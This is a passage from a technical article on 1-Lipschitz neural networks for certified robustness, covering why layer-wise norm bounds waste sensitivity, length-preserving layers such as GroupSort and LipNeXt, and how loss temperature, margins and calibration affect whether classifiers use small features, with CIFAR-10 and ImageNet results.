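The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the second has (1, 1). Each has a norm of √2, so normalising both reduces the unit's output from |x| to |x|/2.

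No choice of weights lets a ReLU network with this constraint reproduce |x| exactly. Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, prove that a ReLU network with a single output, whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1, has at most one linear region where its gradient has length 1. A unit that is off contributes nothing, so the gradient reaches length 1 only where every unit that matters is on, and the network is a single linear function there. The absolute value needs two such regions, one with slope −1 and one with slope 1. With one hidden layer, the slope of a constrained ReLU network can change by at most 1 in total, whereas |x| needs a change of 2. The best symmetric approximation such a network can produce is therefore |x|/2.

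The theorem also rules out the triangular hat function, which rises and then falls at full slope and is a natural way to detect a value in a narrow range. Neumayer and colleagues recommend learnable piecewise-linear activations instead. They prove that, under the same constraint, three linear pieces are enough to match any other activation that acts on one unit at a time.

### How much of the allowance is wasted

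Because the product bound is loose, holding the product at 1 during training makes the network less sensitive than the Lipschitz constraint requires. When the bound was used only to certify a finished network, the same looseness just made the certificate too small. In an earlier example, two layers with norm 3 together multiplied both coordinates by only 1.5. Spectral normalisation divides each layer by 3, which reduces the combined gain to 1/6 in every direction, although a 1-Lipschitz network is allowed a gain of up to 1.

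In *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) show the waste in a simple case by fitting the line y = 50x with networks under various Lipschitz bounds. An ideal method would reach zero error once the bound reached 50. Spectral normalisation needed a bound of about 100, whereas their own design, which controls the Lipschitz constant of the whole function instead of each layer, needed only 50.

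*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies several reasons why the product bound is loose. One is that units can be dead. If y = ReLU(1000x), then ReLU(−1000y) is always 0, but the product bound is a million. Another is that biases determine where each unit is steep. The bound is calculated as if all units reached their steepest slopes at the same input and reinforced one another, but they may be steep in different places or cancel out. A third is scale. With ReLU, dividing a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, but can make the product bound arbitrarily large.

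Some of this slack can be removed with little computation. On a small digit classifier with a product bound of 26.78, a method based on semidefinite programming lowered the bound to 17.88 in nearly five minutes. Searching for a better scale for each unit lowered the original bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of the improvement.

Kuang and colleagues argue that training can remove much of the remaining excess in the product bound if it penalises the bound. Their clearest theoretical case is a stack of square matrices that must multiply to the identity. The product of their norms reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when each matrix is orthogonal up to a scale factor, so that all its singular values are equal. In this case, penalising the bound to make it tight also stops each layer from weakening some directions more than others. Their argument fits an earlier result by Tsuzuku and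 colleagues, whose training for the certificate removed most of the excess in the bound.

The method also replaces ReLU with a pair of outputs, cos x and sin x. As x changes, the pair moves the same distance around a circle, so the activation preserves the length of a very small change. A large change can still disappear, because a full turn returns the pair to its starting point. On MNIST digits, the method reached the lowest training loss at seven of ten Lipschitz bounds between 10 and 100, while a residual design did better at the three tightest. The lower loss made little difference to classification, since test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent for every method at every bound. The method helped more when networks limited to a Lipschitz constant of 1 had to compress and reconstruct digits. Its training error was 12 to 24 per cent below that of principal component analysis,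 the best linear method, while the other constrained networks at best roughly matched principal component analysis.

*A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber et al., 2020) compares spectral normalisation with a gradient penalty, which adds a term to the loss when the gradient's norm at sampled points differs from a chosen value. The networks had to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. A four-layer network with spectral normalisation and a Lipschitz constant of 1 fitted the data poorly, while an unconstrained network and one with a gradient penalty fitted it well. Spectral normalisation flattened the function everywhere, including where there was no data, whereas the penalty acted mainly near the data and left the norms of individual layers largely unconstrained.

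The two networks were not compared at equal Lipschitz constants, because a gradient penalty guarantees no bound and that network could be steeper wherever the fit required it. Rosca and colleagues found that raising the constant to 10, or rescaling the data, made spectral normalisation fit much better. A good part of the failure therefore came from a bound that was too tight for the spacing of the points, rather than from the layer-by-layer method.

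### Normalisation layers can break the bound

Batch normalisation, unlike spectral normalisation, rescales each feature according to its size across the batch of examples. After training, a network normally uses fixed scales, so the operation is linear and its norm is the largest scale factor. A feature with a typical size of 0.01 is multiplied by 100. This can restore a signal that earlier layers weakened, but the Lipschitz bound must then include the factor of 100.

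The problem is worse when the scales are computed from the current batch. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the input Lipschitz constant can then grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal. Their proof starts with two nearly identical inputs, one of which has a very faint component in a direction that the other lacks. Repeated rescaling magnifies this component until the two outputs are far apart. The proof uses specially chosen weights, so trained networks need not behave this badly.

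Soleymani and colleagues' experiments on three image datasets show the predicted pattern. Noise that added new directions to an image reduced accuracy and margins much more than equally strong noise confined to the directions already present. In one example, confined noise made a handwritten 5 look more like an 8, and the network still confidently answered 5, but barely noticeable noise on individual pixels made it misclassify the digit. They did not test small patches, but a patch often adds a new direction too, so the same mechanism might amplify it. That would not help a 1-Lipschitz classifier, because the amplification also applies to faint noise and invalidates the certificate.

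### Layers that preserve length

Making all the singular values equal to 1 directly prevents attenuation. A square weight matrix with this property is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects its input and preserves the length of every change. An orthogonal convolution is harder to construct because it must preserve length while combining neighbouring pixels.

A layer can blur its input without shrinking a single-pixel change overall if a second channel keeps what the blur loses. Along one row of pixels, the first output channel could hold half the sum of each pixel and its left neighbour, which is a blur, and the second could hold half their difference, which detects edges. A single-pixel change of 1 then appears as 0.5 and 0.5 in the first channel and as 0.5 and −0.5 in the second. The squares of these four values add up to 1, which equals the square of the original change.

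Li and colleagues build larger orthogonal convolutions from simple steps. Each step splits the channel values at every pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one part in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel. The parts stay perpendicular after the move, so the total length doesn't change. Alternating horizontal and vertical steps produces a kernel of any size. Orthogonal convolutions form separate families, however, and gradual training can't move from one family to another. For a one-dimensional kernel of width 3 with 64 channels, their formula gives 258 families. They prove that doubling the number of channels lets a single family represent everything their construction can produce with the original number.

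Orthogonal weights achieve little if ReLU follows them. Anil and others therefore introduced GroupSort in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so a small change in them keeps its length. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin, and it can represent the absolute value exactly. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights of (1, −1)/√2 give |x|. Both weight vectors have length 1.

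Sorting maps some different inputs to the same output. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart, but both become (1, 0). GroupSort therefore guarantees full sensitivity only to changes that preserve the order within each group.

Residual layers take another approach, in which the signal passes through unless the layer acts on it. The convex potential layer, which Kuang and colleagues use as a baseline, computes

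h − (2/‖W‖²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. If every ReLU is off, the output equals h and nothing shrinks. When units are on, the subtraction multiplies some directions by a number between −1 and 1. A direction that W passes at full strength gets a factor of −1, so it flips over and keeps its length. One that W passes at 0.71 of full strength (when all the units are on) gets a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 and vanishes. These layers can therefore preserve every direction but are not certain to. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which layers of this type became nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

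MaxMin is a layer of this form. With W equal to the single column (−1, 1)/√2 and no bias, the formula swaps two numbers when the second is larger and otherwise leaves them unchanged. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that sorting three numbers may not be possible in one such step, and proves that a related family of networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

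### Spatial shifts in LipNeXt

LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about single-channel convolutions with wrap-around edges. Such a convolution preserves the length of every change only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with such a kernel can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

The theorem needs the image to be large compared with the kernel, a condition its statement omits. On a ring of just three pixels, the kernel (2, 2, −1)/3 preserves length with three non-zero entries. The theorem holds for ordinary image sizes, as a short argument shows. A convolution preserves length only if its kernel is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel had two or more non-zero entries, some shifted copy would overlap it only where one outermost non-zero entry met the opposite one. The product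 of those two entries isn't zero, so the kernel and its copy would not be perpendicular.

A filter that detects an edge or a spot within one channel must therefore weaken some signals, as both the blur and its opposite did. LipNeXt instead detects patterns by mixing channels. Each block first adds a learned value for each position, then rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix. The block then shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. Another orthogonal matrix combines the values now at each pixel, and the activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Every step preserves the length of a small change, provided the change reverses no signs. Without the shifts, the network can't compare neighbouring pixels, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

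Hu and colleagues also changed how they train orthogonal matrices. Earlier methods trained an unconstrained matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at every step, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current orthogonal matrix by a small rotation. Because the rotation is small, a few terms of a power series approximate it well, and a full correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

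### What length-preserving layers leave unsolved

Orthogonal layers don't raise the Lipschitz bound's limit on how much the output can change. They also preserve faint noise across the whole image just as well as a local patch with the same L2 norm, so they don't make the network more sensitive to the patch.

The final layer still has to discard information. If it maps 1,024 pooled features to ten class scores, changes along at least 1,014 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the scores. This is true even if all ten singular values of the weight matrix are exactly 1, so that the layer preserves the length of gradients passed back from the scores.

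Pooling also weakens the signal as much as before. Orthogonal layers can carry the faint 3-by-3 patch from the earlier examples to the pool at its full length of 0.52. Suppose it arrives as a single activation at an empty position, in a channel whose other activations have a combined length of 10. The output of the ℓ2 pool then changes by 0.0135, about a fortieth of the patch's length. If the network has learned to keep a channel empty except for this feature, the output changes by the full 0.52.

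## What decides whether a bounded classifier uses a small feature

A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so a limit on how fast the scores change does not by itself limit which labels the classifier can assign. Dividing all the scores of any trained network by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing the label of any input, including an image whose label depends on nine faint pixels. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this argument against the common belief that 1-Lipschitz networks make weaker classifiers. They accept that it fails for regression, where the size of the output matters.

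The argument is correct, so a Lipschitz bound alone never forces a classifier to ignore a small feature. But dividing the scores also shrinks the margins. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 10,000 and a margin of 10 on some image, dividing its scores by 10,000 reduces the constant to 1 and the margin to 0.001. Under an ordinary training loss, a margin of 0.001 is hardly better than a tie, so the loss does little to push a network that is 1-Lipschitz from the start of training toward this solution.

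### Any decision boundary is possible

Any existing network can be rescaled into a 1-Lipschitz classifier that makes the same decisions. A classifier can also use the distance to its decision boundary as a score. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues make this distance positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. The result is the signed distance function, f(x), whose sign gives the label.

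The function f is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most ‖x − x′‖ between any two inputs x and x′. If the inputs lie on the same side of the boundary, one route from x to the boundary goes through x′ and on to the boundary point nearest x′. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore at most ‖x − x′‖ more than the distance from x′. The same holds with x and x′ swapped, so f changes by at most ‖x − x′‖. If the inputs lie on opposite sides, f changes by the sum of their distances to the boundary. This sum is at most ‖x − x′‖ because the straight line between them crosses the boundary.

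The boundary can have any shape, as long as each class's region is a closed set. Béthune and colleagues also show that the signed distance to the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier gives the best certificates available at that accuracy. Nobody can build this function directly, because that would require already knowing the most accurate classifier.

Their experiments support the claim about shape. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners at every scale, and it followed the outline closely. In a harder test, they replaced all the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with random ones. A 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units fitted 99.9 per cent of these labels. With another loss, it fitted 99.8 per cent and had a certified radius of at least 36/255 on 91 per cent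 of the training images. Accuracy on new images was 1 per cent, the level expected by chance, so the network had memorised the labels despite the constraint.

### What the approximation theorems add

The argument also needs a theorem that 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate the signed distance function. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that GroupSort networks with groups of two can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The theorem requires each row of the first weight matrix to have length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices to sum to at most 1. Practical networks usually limit the spectral norm instead, and the paper left open whether the theorem holds for them. Béthune and colleagues rely on the theorem in their proofs, but they trained networks with orthogonal layers because these worked best.

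*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* gives a more explicit construction for residual networks. Any 1-Lipschitz function made of flat pieces is a maximum of several minimums of linear functions, each with a slope of at most 1. A residual layer can compute the larger and the smaller of two numbers exactly, as MaxMin does, so a stack of these layers can reproduce the function. With enough flat pieces, such a function can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

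In a second version of the theorem, the network needs only d + 3 units per layer for an input with d values, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. It carries a copy of the input through every layer and adds the linear pieces one at a time, so it needs more layers instead of wider ones.

The first version doesn't constrain the norm of the opening layer. Existing networks of this type do, so it does not cover them. The second version gives no limit on depth. The paper extends the first theorem to several outputs, but the networks in that extension may themselves break the Lipschitz bound. One way to avoid this in classification is to use a separate 1-Lipschitz function for each class. The difference between two scores is then 2-Lipschitz, so the certified radius is M/2 instead of M/√2.

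None of these theorems shows that training will find the right network. Small features also require a more accurate approximation of the signed distance. If two inputs with different labels are 0.5 apart, at least one is within 0.25 of the decision boundary, and an error larger than that can flip its label. If the inputs are 4 apart, errors of up to 2 may leave both labels unchanged.

### Why the loss favours broad features

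The usual training loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−τm)),

where m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. This margin is negative when the network is wrong. The temperature τ multiplies the scores, and most software sets it to 1 by default.

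This loss keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. An unconstrained network that classifies its training examples correctly can always lower the loss by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that the network's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero. As the constant grows, the network can turn even a tiny difference between two inputs into a large margin.

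In a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant L, if two inputs from different classes differ only by a feature of length d, their margins sum to at most √2·L·d. Training that rewards large margins therefore favors features that move the input a long way.

### A broad feature against a small one

Suppose each input has two features, one broad and one small, each with two possible values, and the two classes are equally common. Flipping the broad feature moves the input by 4, about as much as brightening a whole 32-by-32 colour image by 0.07. Flipping the small feature moves it by 0.5, about as much as brightening a 3-by-3 patch by 0.1. The small feature always matches the label, but the broad one matches it only 90 per cent of the time, so the two conflict on 10 per cent of inputs.

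Let a be the margin on inputs where the features agree, and c the margin where they conflict. Flipping the small feature turns an input of the first kind into one of the second kind with the opposite label, only 0.5 away. With L = 1, this gives

a + c ≤ √2 × 0.5 = 0.71.

Training minimises the average loss, 0.9 · log(1 + e^(−τa)) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^(−τc)). At the minimum, moving a little margin from one group to the other brings no gain, which means that

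0.9 / (1 + e^(τa)) = 0.1 / (1 + e^(τc)).

At τ = 1, the solution is a = 2.29 and c = −1.58. The network follows the broad feature and misclassifies every conflicting input. A 1-Lipschitz network could classify all the inputs correctly, but its average loss would then be at least 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the solution that gets 10 per cent wrong.

In this solution, the network responds to the small feature as strongly as the bound allows. Flipping the feature lowers the difference between the two scores by 0.71, from 2.29 to 1.58, so the same class still has the higher score. Layers that preserve length perfectly would not change this outcome, because the small feature already has its full effect on the scores and the broad feature still outweighs it.

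At τ = 10, the solution changes to a = 0.47 and c = 0.24, or 4.67 and 2.40 after multiplying by τ. All inputs are now classified correctly. A margin of 0.47 already gives a low loss at this temperature, so increasing it further would barely reduce the loss, and the remaining margin can go to the conflicting inputs.

The switch happens at a temperature of about 4. More generally, if the broad feature matches the label with probability p, and is long enough not to limit the margins itself, the small feature decides the conflicting cases only if

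τ · d > ln((3p − 1)/(1 − p)) / √2.

The right-hand side is 2.0 for p = 0.9 and 3.7 for p = 0.99. At τ = 1, a feature that corrects a 90-per-cent-reliable cue must therefore have a length of more than 2. If the cue is 99 per cent reliable, the small feature in the example needs a temperature of about 7.5. A classifier is most likely to miss a small feature that matters only in rare cases.

Béthune and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two classes, each made up of a large cluster with 90 per cent of its points and a small one with 10 per cent. At a high temperature, the best 1-Lipschitz function fits both clusters, but at a low temperature it ignores the small ones as if they were noise. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the loss for a point with margin m is approximately log 2 − τm/2, so only the average margin matters. They prove that a classifier trained for the largest average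 margin can have an error rate close to 50 per cent even if the classes don't overlap.

### Temperature on real images

On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues trained the same 1-Lipschitz network at six temperatures. It had 1.6 million parameters, and they used no data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). The results, in per cent, were:

| τ | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
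|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the temperature τ from 1 to 4 added 11 percentage points of accuracy without changing the layers or the Lipschitz bound. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the default temperature is partly responsible for the poor reputation of these networks. Another small network reached 88.2 per cent accuracy after they tuned the loss. These results support the explanation from the two-feature example but don't prove it, because the experiment doesn't identify which additional features the networks used at higher temperatures.

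High temperatures have a drawback even if certificates don't matter. With only 2 per cent of the training images, a high temperature no longer improved accuracy, which was 37.8 per cent at τ = 8 and 38.5 per cent at τ = 1. A network that can base its decisions on small differences between images can also base them on accidental differences, and it needs more data to tell them apart.

The certificates also become looser as the temperature τ rises. At τ = 0.25, 29.7 per cent of test images were correctly classified with a certified radius of 108/255, and 35.1 per cent were still correctly classified under an attack of that size. At τ = 8, the two figures were 2 and 38.8 per cent. Some of the certified accuracy lost at high temperatures is therefore due to looser certificates rather than lower robustness.

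The same adjustment is available in object detection, where Lébé and colleagues apply the temperature to the classification part of the loss only.

### Choosing how much margin is enough

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but by less and less. The hinge loss, max(0, h − m), reaches zero once the margin m reaches a chosen target h. A certified radius of ε requires a margin of √2·L·ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, so √2·L·ε is a natural choice for h.

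In the two-feature example, the radius determines whether a classifier can certify every input. Inputs that differ only in the small feature are 0.5 apart, so if they get different labels, their certified radii can add up to at most 0.5. Both inputs can have a radius of 36/255 (0.14), so a classifier that uses the small feature can certify every input at that radius. At 108/255 (0.42), only one input in each pair can be both certified and correctly labelled. Choosing the more common input in each pair gives a CRA of 90 per cent, the highest any classifier can reach.

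A classifier can still classify every input correctly under that ceiling. The common inputs, on which the features agree, can have a radius of 0.42, and the conflicting inputs can have a radius of up to 0.08. Training with the hinge loss and a target margin of 0.60, which corresponds to a radius of 108/255, leads to this solution. Once the common inputs meet the target, extra margin on them does not reduce the loss, so the remaining 0.11 goes to the conflicting inputs. If the target exceeds 0.71, the common inputs take more than the total margin available, and the conflicting inputs are misclassified.

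An offset sets a target margin within cross-entropy by subtracting a constant ξ from the correct class's score before computing the loss. The correct class's score must then exceed the others by ξ to give the same loss as a tie would without the offset. Tsuzuku and colleagues' training for the certificate has the same effect. With two classes, the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−τ(m − ξ))), where m is the margin and τ is the temperature. At very high temperatures, it approaches a multiple of the hinge loss with target ξ.

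At moderate temperatures, the offset can undo the benefit of a higher τ. The table gives the best solution for each loss in the two-feature example, with accuracy and CRA in per cent:

| Loss | Margin, features agree | Margin, features conflict | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | 2.29 | −1.58 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 10 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
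| Cross-entropy, τ = 10, offset 0.60 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Hinge, target 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

With an offset of 0.60, the temperature must exceed about 19 before the network classifies the conflicting inputs correctly. Three of the four solutions have the same CRA at 108/255, although only one of those three uses the small feature to decide the label. A developer who chose a loss by this score alone could not tell those three apart and would reject the fourth, which is the only solution that certifies every input at 36/255.

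Béthune and colleagues found that tuning cross-entropy, the hinge loss or a combined loss traded a network's accuracy against its certified accuracy along a curve on CIFAR-10. They therefore recommend comparing two architectures by their whole curves, because a single setting may favour one of them.

### Sharing out a limited margin

Several newer losses build the certificate into training. GloRo, from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), uses the Lipschitz bound to increase the margin between the correct class and the runner-up. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) compares GloRo with EMMA, which adjusts the scores of all the incorrect classes before computing cross-entropy, by amounts that change during training. With two classes, both methods act on the only incorrect class, but with many classes EMMA can push down the scores of several high-scoring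 incorrect classes at once.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) adds a separate penalty for small certified radii, but applies it only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly. In the two-feature example, a network that starts by following the broad feature would misclassify the conflicting inputs, so the penalty would not apply to them. The penalty would push the network to enlarge margins that are already large, and only the ordinary part of the loss would pull it towards the small feature.

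Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, criticise an earlier method on similar grounds. Certificate regularisation subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss for every correctly classified input, so it keeps rewarding margins however large they are. They argue that a Lipschitz network can't give every input a large margin and should stop spending effort on inputs that already have one. Their logit annealing loss is

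−(1/τ) · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after applying the offset and the temperature. (They write the temperature as T = 1/τ.) The new factor, (1 − p)^β, shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so confident examples soon stop affecting training.

Annealing can make the classifier use the small feature without a higher temperature, but only if the annealing is strong. In the two-feature example at τ = 1 with no offset, the classifier gets every input right with β = 5, with a margin of 0.02 on the conflicting inputs and 0.68 on the rest. With β = 2, it still misclassifies the conflicting inputs, with a margin of about −0.3.

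Lai and colleagues' theorem on the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks is too weak to support their argument much at realistic sizes. It limits capacity to L times the average length of the inputs, divided by the desired margin. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of 27.7. For inputs of that length, with L = 1 and a margin of 1, the theorem guarantees only that the average loss exceeds a negative number, which is always true. The limit on summed margins is a better reason to think that margin is scarce, since it applies directly to any two nearby inputs with different labels.

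The experiments are more convincing. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation also raised the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, whereas annealing raised it only to 0.080. On ImageNet, annealing alone improved accuracy from 47.3 to 47.8 per cent and CRA at 108/255 from 16.9 to 18.7 per cent.

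On CIFAR-10, annealing raised the accuracy of the smaller of two networks from 80.5 to 81.2 per cent and its CRA at 36/255 from 68.9 to 69.7 per cent, but lowered its CRA at 108/255 from 42.7 to 40.7 per cent. This pattern would be expected if the loss reduces the margin on the most secure images and increases it on harder ones. Lai and colleagues did not test whether those harder images depend on small features, so that remains unknown.

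### Setting the scale by calibration

Multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by τ gives a network whose constant is at most τ. Training with L = 1 and τ = 10 is therefore the same as training with L = 10 and τ = 1. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *LiST* to set L automatically. They argue that a low L prevents a network from fitting sharp changes between nearby regions of high certainty, which makes it less confident than the data justify.

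One method looks for a Lipschitz bound L at which the network is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence, for example, are correct 80 per cent of the time. After each pass through the training data, it finds the T for which dividing the network's scores by T gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident. The method then replaces L with L/T and continues training. Once L has settled, the method fixes it and adds the held-out images to the training data.

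Dividing a finished network's scores by T doesn't change its decisions or its certified radii. The division affects which features the network learns only if it is applied during training. For a finished 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, multiplying the scores by about 1.85 gave the best calibration. Among networks trained with different values of L, the one with L = 32 was the best calibrated.

On CIFAR-10, the method settled at L = 34.66, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to nearly the same result. Accuracy was 86.6 per cent, and certified robust accuracy (CRA) at a radius of 36/255 was 34.5 per cent. Fixing L at 4 gave 78.2 per cent accuracy and 62.1 per cent CRA, while fixing it at 1 gave 63.1 per cent accuracy and 55.9 per cent CRA. Tightening the bound from 4 to 1 therefore reduced both accuracy and CRA at this radius.

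In the two-feature example, the rule would recover the small feature. At L = 1, the network misclassifies every conflicting input, but its average confidence is exactly 90 per cent, the same as its accuracy, so average confidence alone would not reveal the problem. Larger scores would still lower the cross-entropy on the held-out data, so the first update raises L to about 1.16. Later updates keep raising L for the same reason, and once L passes 4, the network classifies the conflicting inputs correctly. L would then keep growing, because the labels contain no noise and so no level of confidence is too high.

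With real data, L stops growing, and it stops earlier when there are fewer training images. With 1,000 images instead of 50,000, it settled at 5.20. By the formula for the two-feature example, a feature that corrects a 90-per-cent-reliable cue must be longer than 0.06 at L = 34.66, but longer than 0.38 at L = 5.20. The faint 3-by-3 patch, with a length of 0.52, exceeds both thresholds, while a patch at half that contrast exceeds only the first.

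Chiron and colleagues prove that a calibrated L exists if, among other conditions, the trained network changes smoothly as L changes, but they can't prove that there is only one. The calibrated L also depends on the architecture, the data augmentation and the optimiser. Calibration doesn't determine the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With an offset of 3, the method still produced a well-calibrated network, but accuracy fell from 86.6 to 76.9 per cent and CRA at 36/255 rose from 34.5 to 63.1 per cent.

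## What certified classifiers gain, and what they lose in accuracy

A classifier can certify a radius without losing accuracy if inputs with different correct labels always lie more than twice that radius apart. CIFAR-10 nearly meets this condition because its ten classes are whole objects, such as frogs and trucks, and changing a few pixels rarely turns one into another. Even at a radius of 2.0, nearly five times the largest radius in the usual tests of Lipschitz networks (108/255, or 0.42), a robust classifier could label every CIFAR-10 image correctly. The mistakes that certified networks make on CIFAR-10 therefore probably come from the networks, the loss functions or the amount of data.

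### The best results so far

LipNeXt, the large network with spatial shifts in place of convolutions, appears to have the best results of any method with a deterministic ℓ2 guarantee. Hu and colleagues report these figures for CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
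| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, generated images added | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, generated images added | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Lai and colleagues trained the network BRONet with their logit annealing loss. AOL, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, rescales each weight matrix by an easily computed quantity that guarantees a norm of at most 1. The generated images come from a diffusion model and imitate CIFAR-10.

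Accuracy and CRA are much lower on harder datasets. Trained with generated images, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 63.6 per cent accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with a CRA of 55.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255 and 28.3 per cent at 108/255.

Later work has not clearly improved on these results. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several image benchmarks, but its method adds randomness inside the network, so its results are not directly comparable with those of deterministic methods.

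### What a larger radius costs

Hu and colleagues trained their two-billion-parameter model on ImageNet twice, once for a test radius of 36/255 and once for a radius of 1. Each time, they set the largest radius used in training to 1.5 times the test radius. The first model had 57.0 per cent accuracy on unaltered photographs and 41.2 per cent CRA at its test radius. The second had 41.0 per cent accuracy and 22.4 per cent CRA. Making the radius about seven times as large therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 16 percentage points, with the same architecture and number of parameters.

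The size of this loss depends on the network as well as the radius. LiResNet, an earlier design with 51 million parameters, lost much more accuracy between the same two radii, falling nearly 27 points from 45.6 to 18.8 per cent.

AOL and BRONet show a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. AOL is 10 points less accurate than BRONet but has 6.5 points more CRA at 108/255. At that radius, AOL certifies 68 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 52 per cent for BRONet. Their CRA is almost equal at 72/255, and BRONet's is much higher at 36/255. Which network is better depends on the radius the application needs.

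Much of this contrast probably comes from training rather than the layers. Brau and colleagues explain that Prach and Lampert added a temperature to their loss to get higher CRA at large radii, and that this setting lowers accuracy. SLL, another type of layer, originally had almost the same results as AOL, with 73.3 per cent accuracy and 47.1 per cent CRA at 108/255. When Lai and colleagues trained a smaller SLL network with generated images, it reached 85.6 per cent accuracy and 53.3 per cent CRA at that radius. The seven types of layer they compared differed by less than 2 points in accuracy and just over 2 points in CRA at that radius.

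### Model size and the law of robustness

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that certified networks are too small. Hu and colleagues tested this on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide, which gives it about 16 times as many parameters, raised accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and CRA from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Neither figure had levelled off at the largest width. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers helped less, adding 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of CRA.

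On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy by 3.5 points and CRA at radius 36/255 by 2 points, but lowered CRA at 108/255 by 2.6 points. When Hu and colleagues scaled the network up further, accuracy kept rising while CRA fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones.

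Theory also links robustness to network size. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, which holds under certain assumptions about the data. To fit n training examples of d input values each with a small Lipschitz constant, a network needs far more than n·d parameters. For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which is within the range of current networks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so at 224 by 224 pixels n·d is about 190 billion, nearly 100 times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt. These numbers are a rough guide, because the law leaves out constant factors and real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

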